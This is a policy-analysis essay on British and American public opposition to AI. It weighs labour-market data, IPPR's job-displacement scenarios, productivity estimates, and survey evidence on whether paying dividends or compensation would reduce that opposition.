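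Supporters of different parties disagree about what to do. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, 47% of people supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, but 38% among Conservative voters. Reform UK voters were almost evenly divided, with 34% for and 31% against. Left-wing voters tend to like taxes on business more than right-wing voters do, so these differences may show little about attitudes to AI. People can also support the tax without being hostile to AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called for something similar. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), who studied how political orientation shapes British attitudes to AI, argue that the technology raises basic questions about power and fairness. If so, party differences will probably widen.

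For now, Labour's leaders and voters are further apart on an AI tax than Conservative leaders and voters are on most taxes. Neither Starmer nor Burnham proposed one, and Burnham's business secretary has argued against a law to slow AI down. Labour could come under pressure from the Greens and Liberal Democrats, whose voters are just as keen on an AI tax.

Opposition has probably affected policy most clearly on copyright, where ministers dropped the idea of a broad exception for AI training after a long campaign by writers and artists. Burnham's turn to safety in November looks less like a response to public opinion, because it followed a cyberattack on his government.

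### The United States

American opposition has gone much further. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in Congress for a national moratorium on AI data centres, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause on approvals in August 2026, according to the reports Byrne cites. The Tony Blair Institute says a growing number of local authorities have passed restrictions. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults became especially sceptical.

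Powell and Jung use the American experience as a warning for Europe, and they have a point about the speed of the change. But it isn't clear that Americans are rejecting AI. Byrne quotes the think tank Third Way, which concluded that opposition to data centres has less to do with feelings about AI than with anger at large corporations and government. That fits Jain's poll, in which few voters put AI near the top of their concerns. A politician can win support for stopping a data centre from people who mainly want lower electricity bills.

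The planning system may also explain some of the difference between the countries. An American county or state can often stop a project by itself, so local anger quickly leads to a moratorium. In England a minister can take the decision away from the council, as Rayner did. This makes moratoriums less likely in Britain, but residents who lose such a fight know that the national government overruled them.

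## What AI has done so far to British output and jobs

Unemployment has fallen since IPPR told journalists in April to expect "significant labour market disruption" within twelve months. The CBI (2026), an employers' group, reported a rate of 5.2% for the last quarter of 2025, a level last seen at the start of 2021. By the summer of 2026 the rate had fallen to 4.6%, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). But employers were advertising fewer jobs than at any time since 2014, outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026).

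| Measure | Before the forecast | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% (October–December 2025) | 4.6% (July–September 2026) |
| Employment rate, ages 16 to 64 | 75.1% (September–November 2025) | 75.4% (July–September 2026) |
| Vacancies | 726,000 (November 2025–January 2026) | 690,000 (August–October 2026) |

The fall in vacancies has also slowed. Vacancies fell by 73,000 in the year to January 2026 and by 36,000 in the nine months after that.

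The ONS has warned that changes to its household survey make short-term movements in unemployment less certain, so some of the improvement may not be real. Payroll records show a weaker jobs market, with the number of employees falling by 84,000, or 0.3%, in the year to July, according to Xinhua's *Britain's unemployment rate at 4.9 pct in May-July* (2026). Payrolls leave out the self-employed, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the fall in payrolls is slow, and it began before IPPR's forecast.

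Redundancies have not surged either. They fell to 108,000 in the three months to May, the lowest since the previous July, according to MoneyWeek's *Is the UK labour market steadying?* (2026). Employers seem to be keeping existing staff and hiring fewer new people. AI could be the cause, because leaving a post empty is easier than sacking someone, but so could anything else that makes employers nervous about costs.

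### Other reasons to hire less

The ONS points to small businesses and the cost of labour to explain the fall in vacancies. The CBI likewise blamed "business cost pressures" for the cooling market in January. The pattern of job losses supports this explanation, although employers' organisations have an interest in complaining about taxes and wages.

In April 2025 the government raised employers' national insurance from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000, though reliefs shelter some of the smallest firms. For a part-time waiter on £15,000, the employer's bill rose from £814 to £1,500, an increase worth 4.6% of the waiter's pay. For a programmer on £60,000, it rose from £7,024 to £8,250, an increase worth 2% of pay. The tax rise should therefore have hurt employers of low-paid, part-time staff most, whereas AI should have mainly hurt office workers.

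The losses have been heaviest in retail and hospitality, where the tax rise would be expected to hit hardest. Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, says in the institute's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) that the two sectors lost 140,000 jobs in a year. That is more than the total fall in payrolls, which suggests that the rest of the economy gained jobs overall, although the two figures cover slightly different periods and count jobs differently. AI may have replaced some shop work, but it doesn't do hospitality work such as clearing tables.

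Interest rates and earlier over-hiring matter more than AI for the longer decline in vacancies. Vacancies peaked at about 1.3 million in the spring of 2022, when companies were competing for staff after the pandemic. The Bank of England began raising interest rates in December 2021 and took them from 0.1% to 5.25% by August 2023. Vacancies had already been falling for months when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI didn't start the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

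### Exposed occupations and young workers

National totals can hide harm to particular groups of workers. If employers cut 100,000 administrative jobs and created 100,000 in care, the unemployment rate might not move, but many of the administrators would be worse off. Better evidence would come from occupations where AI can do most of the work.

There are some signs of trouble in technical work. In 2025 PoliticsHome reported research that found job listings had fallen most sharply for roles such as software engineers and data analysts, while listings for customer-facing jobs such as sales representatives had risen slightly. This is consistent with an effect of AI, since coding was one of the first skilled jobs it could do well, but also with the other explanations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and had more to cut when it became expensive.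 Listings can also fall without job losses if programmers become afraid to change employers, because fewer posts then fall vacant.

To separate AI's effect from other pressures, a researcher would compare more and less exposed jobs inside the same company, before and after it adopted AI. The company's interest payments and sales would affect both groups. If a firm cut its junior analysts by 10% and its less exposed junior sales staff by 4%, the six-point gap would be a rough estimate of AI's effect, provided that the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. Other pressures would explain the 4%.

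Young people are in the worst position. Gray says that around a million are not in education, employment or training, the most since 2013. There was no generative AI in 2013, so a weak economy can produce a figure this bad without it. Shops, pubs and restaurants, which often provide people's first jobs, have been cutting back.

The rise in national insurance can't directly explain the problem for the youngest, because employers pay no national insurance on most workers under 21. The minimum wage might, since the rate for workers aged 18 to 20 rose by about a quarter, from £8.60 an hour in March 2025 to £10.85 in April 2026. Neither cost does much to explain why a graduate can't get a first job at a law firm or a bank. If AI is closing off careers, the effect would probably show up first in graduate jobs like these. The number of young people out of work and education is a poor guide to that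 effect, because most of them are not graduates.

### Two-thirds of the way through the forecast

The twelve months in IPPR's forecast run until April 2027. Almost eight have passed, but the latest unemployment figures cover July to September, three to five months after the forecast. There has been no sudden shock to jobs as a whole. It is too early to rule one out, especially since AI systems have improved a good deal since the spring.

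The forecast will be hard to judge even in April, because IPPR didn't define significant disruption or give a source. Either a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment or the loss of a tenth of administrative jobs would be a reasonable test, but unemployment has fallen so far.

Powell and Jung were more careful in the report itself, but their evidence of early effects is mostly about technology companies. The first article they cite on layoffs, from CNBC, is about a report that Meta planned to cut staff to offset its spending on AI. Cuts made for that reason don't show that AI can do the work of the people laid off.

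Powell (2026) has since become more confident, arguing in June in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* that if AI can turbocharge the economy, it can also disrupt the labour market. This is a fair point to put to ministers who promise growth but rarely mention disruption. But it is an argument about what AI could do, and the British figures published since then show little sign of either effect.

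### IPPR's scenarios from 2024

IPPR's best-known figure on jobs, eight million at risk, comes from an earlier study, *Transformed by AI*. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024) took a list of 22,000 tasks that make up British jobs. For each task, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether a person could do it at least 50% faster with GPT-4 or something like it. They then weighted the answers by the hours people spend on each kind of work.

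They found that 11% of tasks were exposed to AI that was already available, and 59% to "integrated" AI, which can read a company's data and take actions such as placing orders. Secretaries, human resources administrators, marketing staff and writers were among the most exposed to existing AI, and junior jobs were more exposed than senior ones.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked a sample of the model's answers and agreed with them on 87% of tasks for existing AI but only 76% for integrated AI. The larger and better-known estimates are based on the answers for integrated AI, which were less reliable.

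AI can speed up a task without anyone losing their job. Suppose 60% of a ten-person team's work is exposed to AI, and AI halves the time that work takes. Seven people could now do the work of ten. The employer can keep seven and produce as much as before (displacement), or keep all ten and produce over 40% more (augmentation), if customers want that much. IPPR's scenarios apply these two choices to the whole economy. The central scenario assumes that employers displace workers in jobs where more than 40% of tasks are exposed and augment everyone else.

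| Scenario | Jobs lost, existing AI | Output gained, existing AI | Jobs lost, integrated AI | Output gained, integrated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 0 | £92 billion | 0 | £305 billion |
| Central | 545,000 | £64 billion | 4.4 million | £144 billion |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | £0 | 7.9 million | £0 |

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan described these scenarios as tools for thinking and "not predictions". All of them assume that companies use AI wherever they can, and the displacement scenario also assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another. The two authors called that scenario extreme and purely illustrative, but IPPR put its figure in the headline of the press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*. Two years later, with no new research to support the figure, IPPR wrote in a release about workers' rights that it "estimates" that AI could eventually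 displace up to eight million jobs.

The scenarios have no dates, so events can't refute them, but events can show which assumptions look doubtful. The integrated AI described in the study now exists, and agents can carry out long tasks using a company's own systems. Employment has nevertheless held up, so the delay between what AI can do and what companies do with it is longer than a reader of the 2024 press release might have expected. The study itself gave a better account of that delay, in which companies experiment first, then automate a few easy tasks, and cut recruitment before they cut staff.

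To see where displaced workers might go, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan matched automated jobs to similar ones that AI threatened less. They found that some hospitality jobs would have to take on new workers equal to half their existing workforce. But hospitality is now shrinking, for reasons that have little to do with AI. If office jobs do start to disappear, hospitality will already have fewer vacancies for the people who lose them.

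The Tony Blair Institute expected much less, predicting in a 2024 paper on AI and the labour market that AI would raise unemployment by at most 180,000 people by 2030. That is about half a percentage point, less than the unemployment rate has moved since the end of 2025. The prediction is consistent with events so far, but an effect that small would be almost impossible to distinguish from everything else affecting the economy.

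#### Preparing for disruption

Powell and Jung's report lists a study by Jung, *A pandemic preparedness approach to AI labour market disruption*, as due in 2026. The study was not among the recent publications on IPPR's *Carsten Jung* page at the start of December. Its title suggests the sensible idea of preparing for a shock whose timing nobody knows, as governments should for a new virus.

In a May report on worker power, IPPR proposed requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff before introducing it. It also proposed putting workers on company boards, creating "portable benefits" to support people through disruption, and funding retraining through a levy. Consultation would be useful even if no shock arrives, since workers told IPPR about AI systems that set their schedules and monitored their productivity. It would do less for a graduate whom the company never hires,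 because only staff would be consulted.

### What AI could add to output

Economists usually measure the gains from a technology as total factor productivity, meaning the output that growth in labour and capital can't account for. A bakery that hires a second baker and buys a second oven should make about twice as much bread. If it makes more than twice as much, perhaps because it organises the work better, the extra is a rise in total factor productivity.

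For a whole country, economists take the growth in output and subtract the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of national income. If output grows by 2%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 1.5%, and labour receives two-thirds of income, the remainder is 2 − (⅔ × 1) − (⅓ × 1.5), or about 0.8%. That remainder would include AI's contribution, along with the effects of better management, new medicines and errors in the data.

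Byrne reports that the IMF has cited research by Misch and others suggesting that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points a year to this kind of growth in Britain over the medium term. That is above the European average and about the same as the estimate for the United States. The gap between the low and high estimates becomes large over ten years. The sums below assume an economy of £3 trillion and 70 million people, roughly Britain's present size.

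| | 0.1 points a year | 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1.001¹⁰ = 1.010 | 1.005¹⁰ = 1.051 |
| Extra output in the tenth year | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| Value | £30 billion | £153 billion |
| Value per person | £430 | £2,200 |

Most people would never notice a gain at the lower end. A gain at the upper end would be a big change for Britain, where productivity has grown by only about 0.5% a year since the financial crisis, and would make IPPR's case for sharing a windfall much stronger.

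These figures are lower than the OECD's estimates of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, which the Treasury cited in October, partly because the OECD estimated output per worker rather than total factor productivity. When technology improves, companies also invest more, which raises output per worker further. If capital receives a third of national income, output per worker eventually rises by about one and a half times as much as total factor productivity. The IMF-cited range then becomes 0.15 to 0.75 points, which overlaps with the OECD's. The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 estimate, that AI would raise GDP by 0.6% to 6% by 2035, is also close to the range in the table.

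All of these are forecasts. Two years of AI at the IMF-cited rates would have added between 0.2% and 1% to output, but Britain's official GDP figures are too imprecise to prove or disprove a gain of that size. In 2023 the ONS revised its estimate of the size of the economy at the end of 2021 by almost 2%.

#### How many businesses use AI

The gains also depend on companies using the technology. Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, reports evidence to the committee that a quarter of businesses were using AI in late 2025, and 44% of those with more than 250 employees. Bharier and colleagues surveyed small and medium-sized firms and found that over half used it. Some of that difference may be growth, but surveys also differ in whom they ask and what they count as AI. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite an official study that put adoption among large companies at 68% in 2020,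 before ChatGPT existed. The lower figure for 2025 probably reflects such differences between surveys, since it is unlikely that a third of those companies stopped using AI.

Even an accurate figure for AI adoption would count a company where one manager uses a chatbot to tidy emails. Suppose the firms that use AI employ 40% of the workforce, and all of them halve the time spent on the 11% of tasks that IPPR thought existing AI could speed up. They would save 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.5, or 2.2%, of the country's working hours. Most companies have done much less than this. Powell and Jung cite a government study that found adoption concentrated on easy uses.

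### Who has gained

How the gains from AI are divided could matter more than their size. In IPPR's central scenario, integrated AI raises output by £144 billion and 4.4 million people lose their jobs. If those people had earned £30,000 each, they would lose £132 billion a year in total. Everyone else, including company owners, would gain that £132 billion plus the £144 billion of new output. The country would be richer on average, but several million people would be much poorer unless they found other work or the state supported them.

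There is little British evidence so far on how the gains from AI are being shared. Annual growth in total pay slowed to 3.9% in the three months to July, from 4.2% in the previous three months. AI doesn't appear to be pushing up wages generally, but pay growth usually slows when employers hire less, with or without AI. Powell and Jung cite research by Ranganathan and Ye in which AI made work more intense but workers didn't share in the benefits. Employees who finish a report in half the time may, for example, be given a second one to write.

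The share of national income that goes to wages would eventually show a shift towards profits, but it is not sensitive enough yet. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and AI raises output by 1%, with all the gain going to profits. The workers' share falls to 59.4%, well within its usual range. If AI raised output by 5.1% and all the gain went to profits, the share would fall to 57.1%. Economists would notice that fall but might still attribute it to something else.

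IPPR has some historical reason to worry. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to automation. That finding concerns pay differences between groups of workers, so it doesn't show how the gains from automation were divided between wages and profits. AI may also affect different workers from those affected by the machines and software of that period.

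Customers might receive part of the gains as lower prices, which would not appear in wages or profits. Some of the gains will also go to foreign suppliers. If a British insurer saves £100 on a claim by using an American AI model and pays a £30 fee for it, the fee is an import, and only £70 of the saving stays in Britain for the insurer to divide between its staff, shareholders and customers. Britain relies on a few foreign cloud and AI companies, so the share going abroad is more likely to be large.

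Byrne points to technology share prices as a sign that investors are betting on fortunes worth hundreds of billions of pounds. But share prices reflect hopes about future profits, and most of the biggest AI companies are American. British savers whose pensions are invested in global shares already own a small stake in these companies, but people without savings do not.

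## Whether sharing the gains would reduce opposition

Powell and Jung expect opposition to AI to soften if governments show that they will redistribute its benefits. This would work only if many people oppose AI partly because they expect others to gain from it. Those people would also have to notice their own share, believe that it came from AI, and value it enough to outweigh whatever else they dislike about the technology, such as its effect on their children or their work.

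A policy could do fairly well on each of these counts and still change few minds. Suppose 40% of AI's opponents object partly because others will gain, half of those notice a payment and connect it with AI, and a third of those decide that it outweighs their other objections. Then about 7% of opponents (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.33) would change their minds. That would lower the share of people who see more risks than benefits in AI by about 2.5 percentage points, from 38% in the latest ONS survey. All the numbers except the ONS figure are invented, but multiplying higher percentages would also give a result smaller than any one of them.

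The assumption about who gains probably holds in Britain, given the King's College London findings. Researchers have tested parts of the rest, but they mostly tested lower prices, new rules or promises to protect workers, and did not test dividends.

### Experiments on automation and AI

Powell and Jung cite *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025) only as evidence that people are anxious. The political scientist Beatrice Magistro and four colleagues wrote the essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Magistro's team surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 to learn what they wanted governments to do. Each person read four scenarios, drawn at random from 81, in which a company adopted AI or moved work abroad. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones and created data science jobs but eliminated a quarter of factory jobs.

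People then rated possible responses from one to five. Retraining scored highest, averaging about four, followed by regulation and then social spending. Immigration restrictions scored 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2, although Republicans rated immigration restrictions highest. These ratings measure which policies are popular after a shock, but not whether adopting them would make anyone more willing to accept AI, since someone can want both a retraining scheme and a ban.

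An earlier study by the same team, *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing that. It surveyed about 8,000 people, 2,031 of them in Britain and the rest in Australia, Canada and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing labour-saving technology, but the researchers varied the consequences described. Respondents then said how far they agreed that the manufacturer's decision was fair.

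| What people read | Average fairness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| A news story about job and wage losses | 3.23 |
| A vague account of gains and losses | 3.68 |
| Four tables with specific gains and losses | 3.37 |

Mentioning benefits made automation seem fairer, and results differed little between countries. But the texts read by the first two groups also differed in other ways. The news story quoted an employee of 20 years who called the change devastating and expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs, while the vague account had no victims or numbers. The employee's comments probably explain part of the 0.45-point gap. The drop from 3.68 to 3.37 should also worry a government that plans to advertise AI's benefits, because people thought less of the trade-off once they saw figures. In the average table, prices fell by 21% and the firm lost a net 33 jobs.

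Magistro and colleagues also used the tables to compare the effects of different benefits, and price had the largest effect. Fairness ratings averaged 3.19 on a five-point scale when prices stayed the same and 3.52 when they halved. This is some of the best evidence that people judge automation more favourably when they share in the gains. It supports the free-market economists' case at least as well as IPPR's, because the gain came through lower prices. But halving prices is a very large benefit, and it raised the average rating by only a third of a point.

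IPPR argues that government should promote AI and look after the people it hurts. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a similar message on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly showed people an optimistic political statement, a pessimistic one, none, or a balanced one that promised both to promote AI and to protect workers from it.

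Reading the balanced statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for the pessimistic one. Yet people who had read either the balanced or the optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. This does not necessarily mean they were less opposed to AI, because people could choose between petitions for promoting AI, for protecting workers and for doing both. Only about 3% of the sample signed a petition on the website, and about half of those chose the one for doing both.

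Some British evidence supports the other half of IPPR's case, that people will accept AI more readily once they see what it can do. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults. Those who tried generative AI became more positive about it and felt no more at risk, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policies. People can evidently like AI and still want the state to share out its gains.

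This effect has not been strong enough to stop national opinion from worsening while use of AI rose. A few minutes with a helpful chatbot may improve someone's view of chatbots without changing what they expect AI to do to their town or their children's careers.

### Keeping work or replacing income

Powell and Jung claim that people prefer keeping work to having lost income replaced, citing a March 2026 post by the American policy writer Matt Bruenig. The four-country experiment partly supports this claim. Its participants rated eight policies, including a basic income, a job guarantee and a tax on automation, and they rated retraining highest whichever text they had read. Of the eight, a basic income is the most like a citizens' dividend.

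But a job guarantee also ranked below retraining. People seem to want help finding new work more than protection for the work they have, so the finding supports IPPR's plans for retraining better than those to discourage automation.

A dividend would do more to please people with little to complain about than to please those most likely to lead a backlash. Someone who loses a £30,000 job and receives £500 a year has recovered a sixtieth of their pay, while a neighbour who keeps the same job also gets £500 and has lost nothing. Giving 100 people £50 each costs as much as a £5,000 training course for one person. The course would probably do more for the person who needs it, though the other 99 might never hear about it.

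The "transition support" that Powell and Jung mention alongside dividends fits the evidence on preferences better than an equal payment to everyone.

Feeling threatened may also make people favour limits on the technology. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing their most frequent core task. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

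### Automation, trade and votes

Elections offer a longer record than surveys. Magistro and colleagues review studies from Europe and the United States in which workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to vote for left-wing or populist right-wing parties. Most of these studies are about people who lose from technology, but two also cover the winners, which makes them more useful for judging IPPR's claim.

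Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied British workers from 1997 to 2017. Workers with moderate or high education gained from new technology, while the least educated lost slightly. Those who gained became more likely to vote, and to vote for the governing party. In Germany, Schöll and Kurer found that regions that adopted more robots and computers lost manufacturing and routine jobs but gained other jobs, and that people in the new jobs tended to support mainstream parties.

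So people do seem to reward governments when technology makes them better off. But the British winners gained through their own work, which is easier to notice than a yearly payment, and voting for a government doesn't necessarily mean approving of the technology. AI may also reverse the pattern, because it can now do many of the jobs held by the educated office workers who did well out of computers. Voters who used to reward governments for technological change could therefore turn against them.

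Trade is the closest precedent for compensating people who lose from a change that benefits the country as a whole. From 1962 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, which eventually gave workers displaced by imports retraining and extra income support. The *Foreign Affairs* essay cites Yotam Margalit's finding that, during George W. Bush's presidency, the governing party did better in counties where a larger share of laid-off workers qualified for retraining.

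This is evidence that help can soften political anger, but it has limits as a guide to AI. Counties where more workers qualified may have differed in other ways, for example by having stronger unions to help with applications. Margalit's result also concerns support for the governing party, not for trade. Half a century after the programme began, both main candidates in the 2016 presidential election opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the largest trade deal then under consideration. The aid may have been too small to make a difference, or people may have objected to things it could not repair, such as the decline of their town.

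People also don't react to AI quite as they do to trade. The survey in the *Foreign Affairs* essay also led to an academic study by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Its main result is the title of a summary, *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*. If people resent AI less than foreign competition to begin with, there is less anger for compensation to reduce, but reducing it may also be easier.

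### Paying the neighbours

Data centres provide a more direct test, because developers already offer money to the places where they build. Onshore wind developers in Britain did so earlier, and commonly pay about £5,000 a year per megawatt of capacity into a local fund. At that rate, the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre would pay £500,000 a year, or £5 for each person in a town of 100,000.

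American deals can offer about as little. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* describes an agreement in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, under which a city-owned fund will receive up to $18 million over 20 years. That is less than $7 a year for each of the city's roughly 137,000 residents. The developer also promised to invest at least $750 million, which would matter far more to anyone who got a job from it.

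Residents want much larger sums. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June. About 65% opposed a data centre in their area, and fewer than one in five supported one. The project asked the 2,642 non-supporters what one-time tax rebate, paid to all local residents, would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million.

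If the survey answers are taken literally, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise support from about 17% to 59%, but it would cost a developer $240 million in a county of median size. The question also described a company willing to negotiate, which gave people a reason to ask for more than they would accept. On the other hand, some people who agreed to a price in the survey might still object to living beside the building.

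Residents in Britain could accept smaller payments. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants more data centres built, reports in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* that Public First found much less support for them in the United States than in other countries. British ministers have also begun to concentrate payments on those most affected. In 2025 they promised households within 500 metres of new electricity pylons up to £2,500 off their bills over ten years. A data centre developer could afford a similar offer to a few hundred neighbours, though not to a whole town.

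Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported in November that President Trump's "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired. Many Americans judge anything with Trump's name on it by what they think of him, so this doesn't show that dividends never work. But every real dividend will have some politician's name on it, so IPPR cannot assume that voters will judge the money on its own merits.

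#### Bills and rules

People may respond better to protection from a cost than to a cash gift. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey in which three-quarters said they would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. This is a weak test, because almost anyone would prefer that, and people can become more supportive and still be opposed.

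The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* suggests that electricity bills only partly explain people's views on data centres. In this Harvard poll, people who expected a data centre to cut electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than those who expected higher prices. The gap fell by about half once the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of local life. Even the remaining gap may not be caused by price expectations, because people who already like a project tend to believe good things about it.

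Safety rules may reduce opposition as much as money would. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 57% opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% opposed one with safety guardrails. The wording probably exaggerated the difference, since "no rules" makes any project sound reckless. Even so, a 19-point fall is large for an offer that pays residents nothing, and it suggests that a dividend without stronger safety rules would leave much of the opposition in place.

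#### Anger at companies or at AI

All this helps us judge IPPR's claim only if people who oppose data centres are objecting to AI. A later University of Virginia survey partly supports Third Way's view that these opponents are mostly angry at corporations and government. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, describes more opposition to data centres than to nuclear power plants, and attributes the opposition to distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government. Distance from the site mattered less than this distrust.

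That survey was a randomised experiment in which people judged a data centre, a warehouse, a landfill site or a nuclear plant. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge a data centre by what they think of the AI industry, but weigh the pros and cons of the other three.

The trend over time favours Third Way's explanation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the share of Americans opposed to a local data centre rose by 12 points to 61% within months, while their broader views of AI stayed the same. If people were objecting to the technology itself, those views should have worsened too. The most likely explanation is that many people are judging the companies, which fits both the experiment and the trend.

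Distrust of this kind makes sharing the gains more attractive but harder to do. A voter who thinks big companies take everything will like the idea of making them pay, but may not believe that a distrusted company or government will hand over the money. Trust in the public sector's use of AI is low in Britain too, so a promise of dividends in ten years' time might not persuade many people, and a small payment this year might persuade more.

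### Bribes and shares

Offering money can also increase opposition. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a part of Switzerland being considered for a nuclear waste store whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. Some people had been willing to accept the store out of duty to their country, and offering payment made the decision a commercial one.

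AI's supporters in Britain are probably not acting out of duty, so there is less sense of duty for payments to undermine. The Virginia survey also suggests that many people can be won over with money. The risk that payments backfire is greatest when the objection is moral. A parent who thinks chatbots harm children could see an offer of £500 as an attempt to buy their silence.

Several AI companies have proposed wealth funds and new taxes. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, compares a social contract written in advance by the companies to a settlement offer from one side in a negotiation that has not begun. It argues that lasting settlements come from conflict, as when Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and populist movements. The article also argues that if AI destroys jobs on a large scale, workers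 will demand much more than a wealth fund, such as bans on AI in whole industries.

The argument is weaker against IPPR because the think tank wants an elected government to make the offer, and voters can reject a government. IPPR also has links to the labour movement and is not the other side in the negotiation. But the prediction that demands will rise applies to ministers' offers too, since a dividend that seemed generous when unemployment was 4.6% could seem insulting at 8%.

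Waiting until people are angry risks leaving compensation too late. Magistro and her co-authors point out in *Foreign Affairs* that the winners from a change have good reason to promise compensation while they still need support for it, but less reason to pay once the change is irreversible. Something similar happened to America's trade programme, which stopped taking new applications in July 2022, when Congress let its authorisation lapse, while the imports continued.

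Supporters of public ownership can reasonably reply that compensation depends on someone agreeing to pay after the damage is done, whereas an owner has a claim on the profits from the start. A state that buys shares before they rise in value does not have to persuade the winners to give anything up later. Receiving a dividend on your own shares may also feel different from being compensated, because it isn't charity or a bribe.

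Wind power offers some evidence that sharing the gains would reduce opposition. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared attitudes on Gigha, a Scottish island whose residents own its turbines, with those in nearby Kintyre, where companies own them. The islanders were more positive, though the difference was one of degree. They had also bought the whole island a few years earlier and decided for themselves to put up the turbines. A British citizen with a one-in-70-million share of a national fund would have no such control, and might not feel like an owner at all.

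American polls show that public ownership of AI is popular. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten people would make AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the pollsters mentioned that Bernie Sanders backed the idea. In a survey Ramamurti describes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was every citizen, in equal shares.

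These polls don't show that owning a share would make people like AI more. Taking half of a company's stock is a severe measure, and some people may support it because they dislike the company. A government could introduce a very popular AI fund without reducing opposition to AI.

### An experiment for Britain

Ministers could test whether sharing the gains reduces opposition to AI by paying a random sample of adults £500 a year for two years and comparing their views with those of people who received nothing. The recipients would be in three groups, each sent a different letter about the money. One group would be told it was a dividend from the public's stake in AI companies, and another that it was compensation, paid by AI companies, for the disruption they cause. The third group's letter would not mention AI.

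Comparing the dividend with the unexplained payment would separate the effect of sharing AI's gains from the effect of receiving £500. Comparing the dividend with the compensation would show whether ownership makes a difference. Researchers would ask everyone, before the first payment and after the last, whether AI brings more risks than benefits and whether they would support a ban on new data centres. They would also offer a real petition, as Battiston and colleagues did, because signing one takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

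If 38% of the unpaid group thought AI brought more risks than benefits, the trial would need about 1,430 people in each group to detect a fall to 33%. That assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Payments to three groups of that size would cost £4.3 million over two years. Detecting a fall of only 2.5 points, as in the invented example above, would take about 5,800 people in each group and cost £17.4 million. Healey has set aside £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs, so he could afford either version.

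Such a trial would miss the public argument that a national scheme would provoke, with newspapers calling it a bribe and opposition parties promising to double it. To capture some of that, ministers could pair similar towns with proposed data centres and randomly choose which town in each pair gets the dividend. Residents would then hear what their neighbours and local politicians thought of it, and researchers could count formal objections to the planning applications in both towns. The government could test retraining and safety rules in the same way, and would learn which of them reduced opposition most per pound spent.

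## What a sovereign AI fund could own, earn and pay out

Paying a £500 dividend to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost £27.5 billion a year. Ministers have promised the Sovereign AI Fund £560 million in total, including £60 million in the October Budget. That whole sum would be enough to pay £500 once to about one adult in 50.

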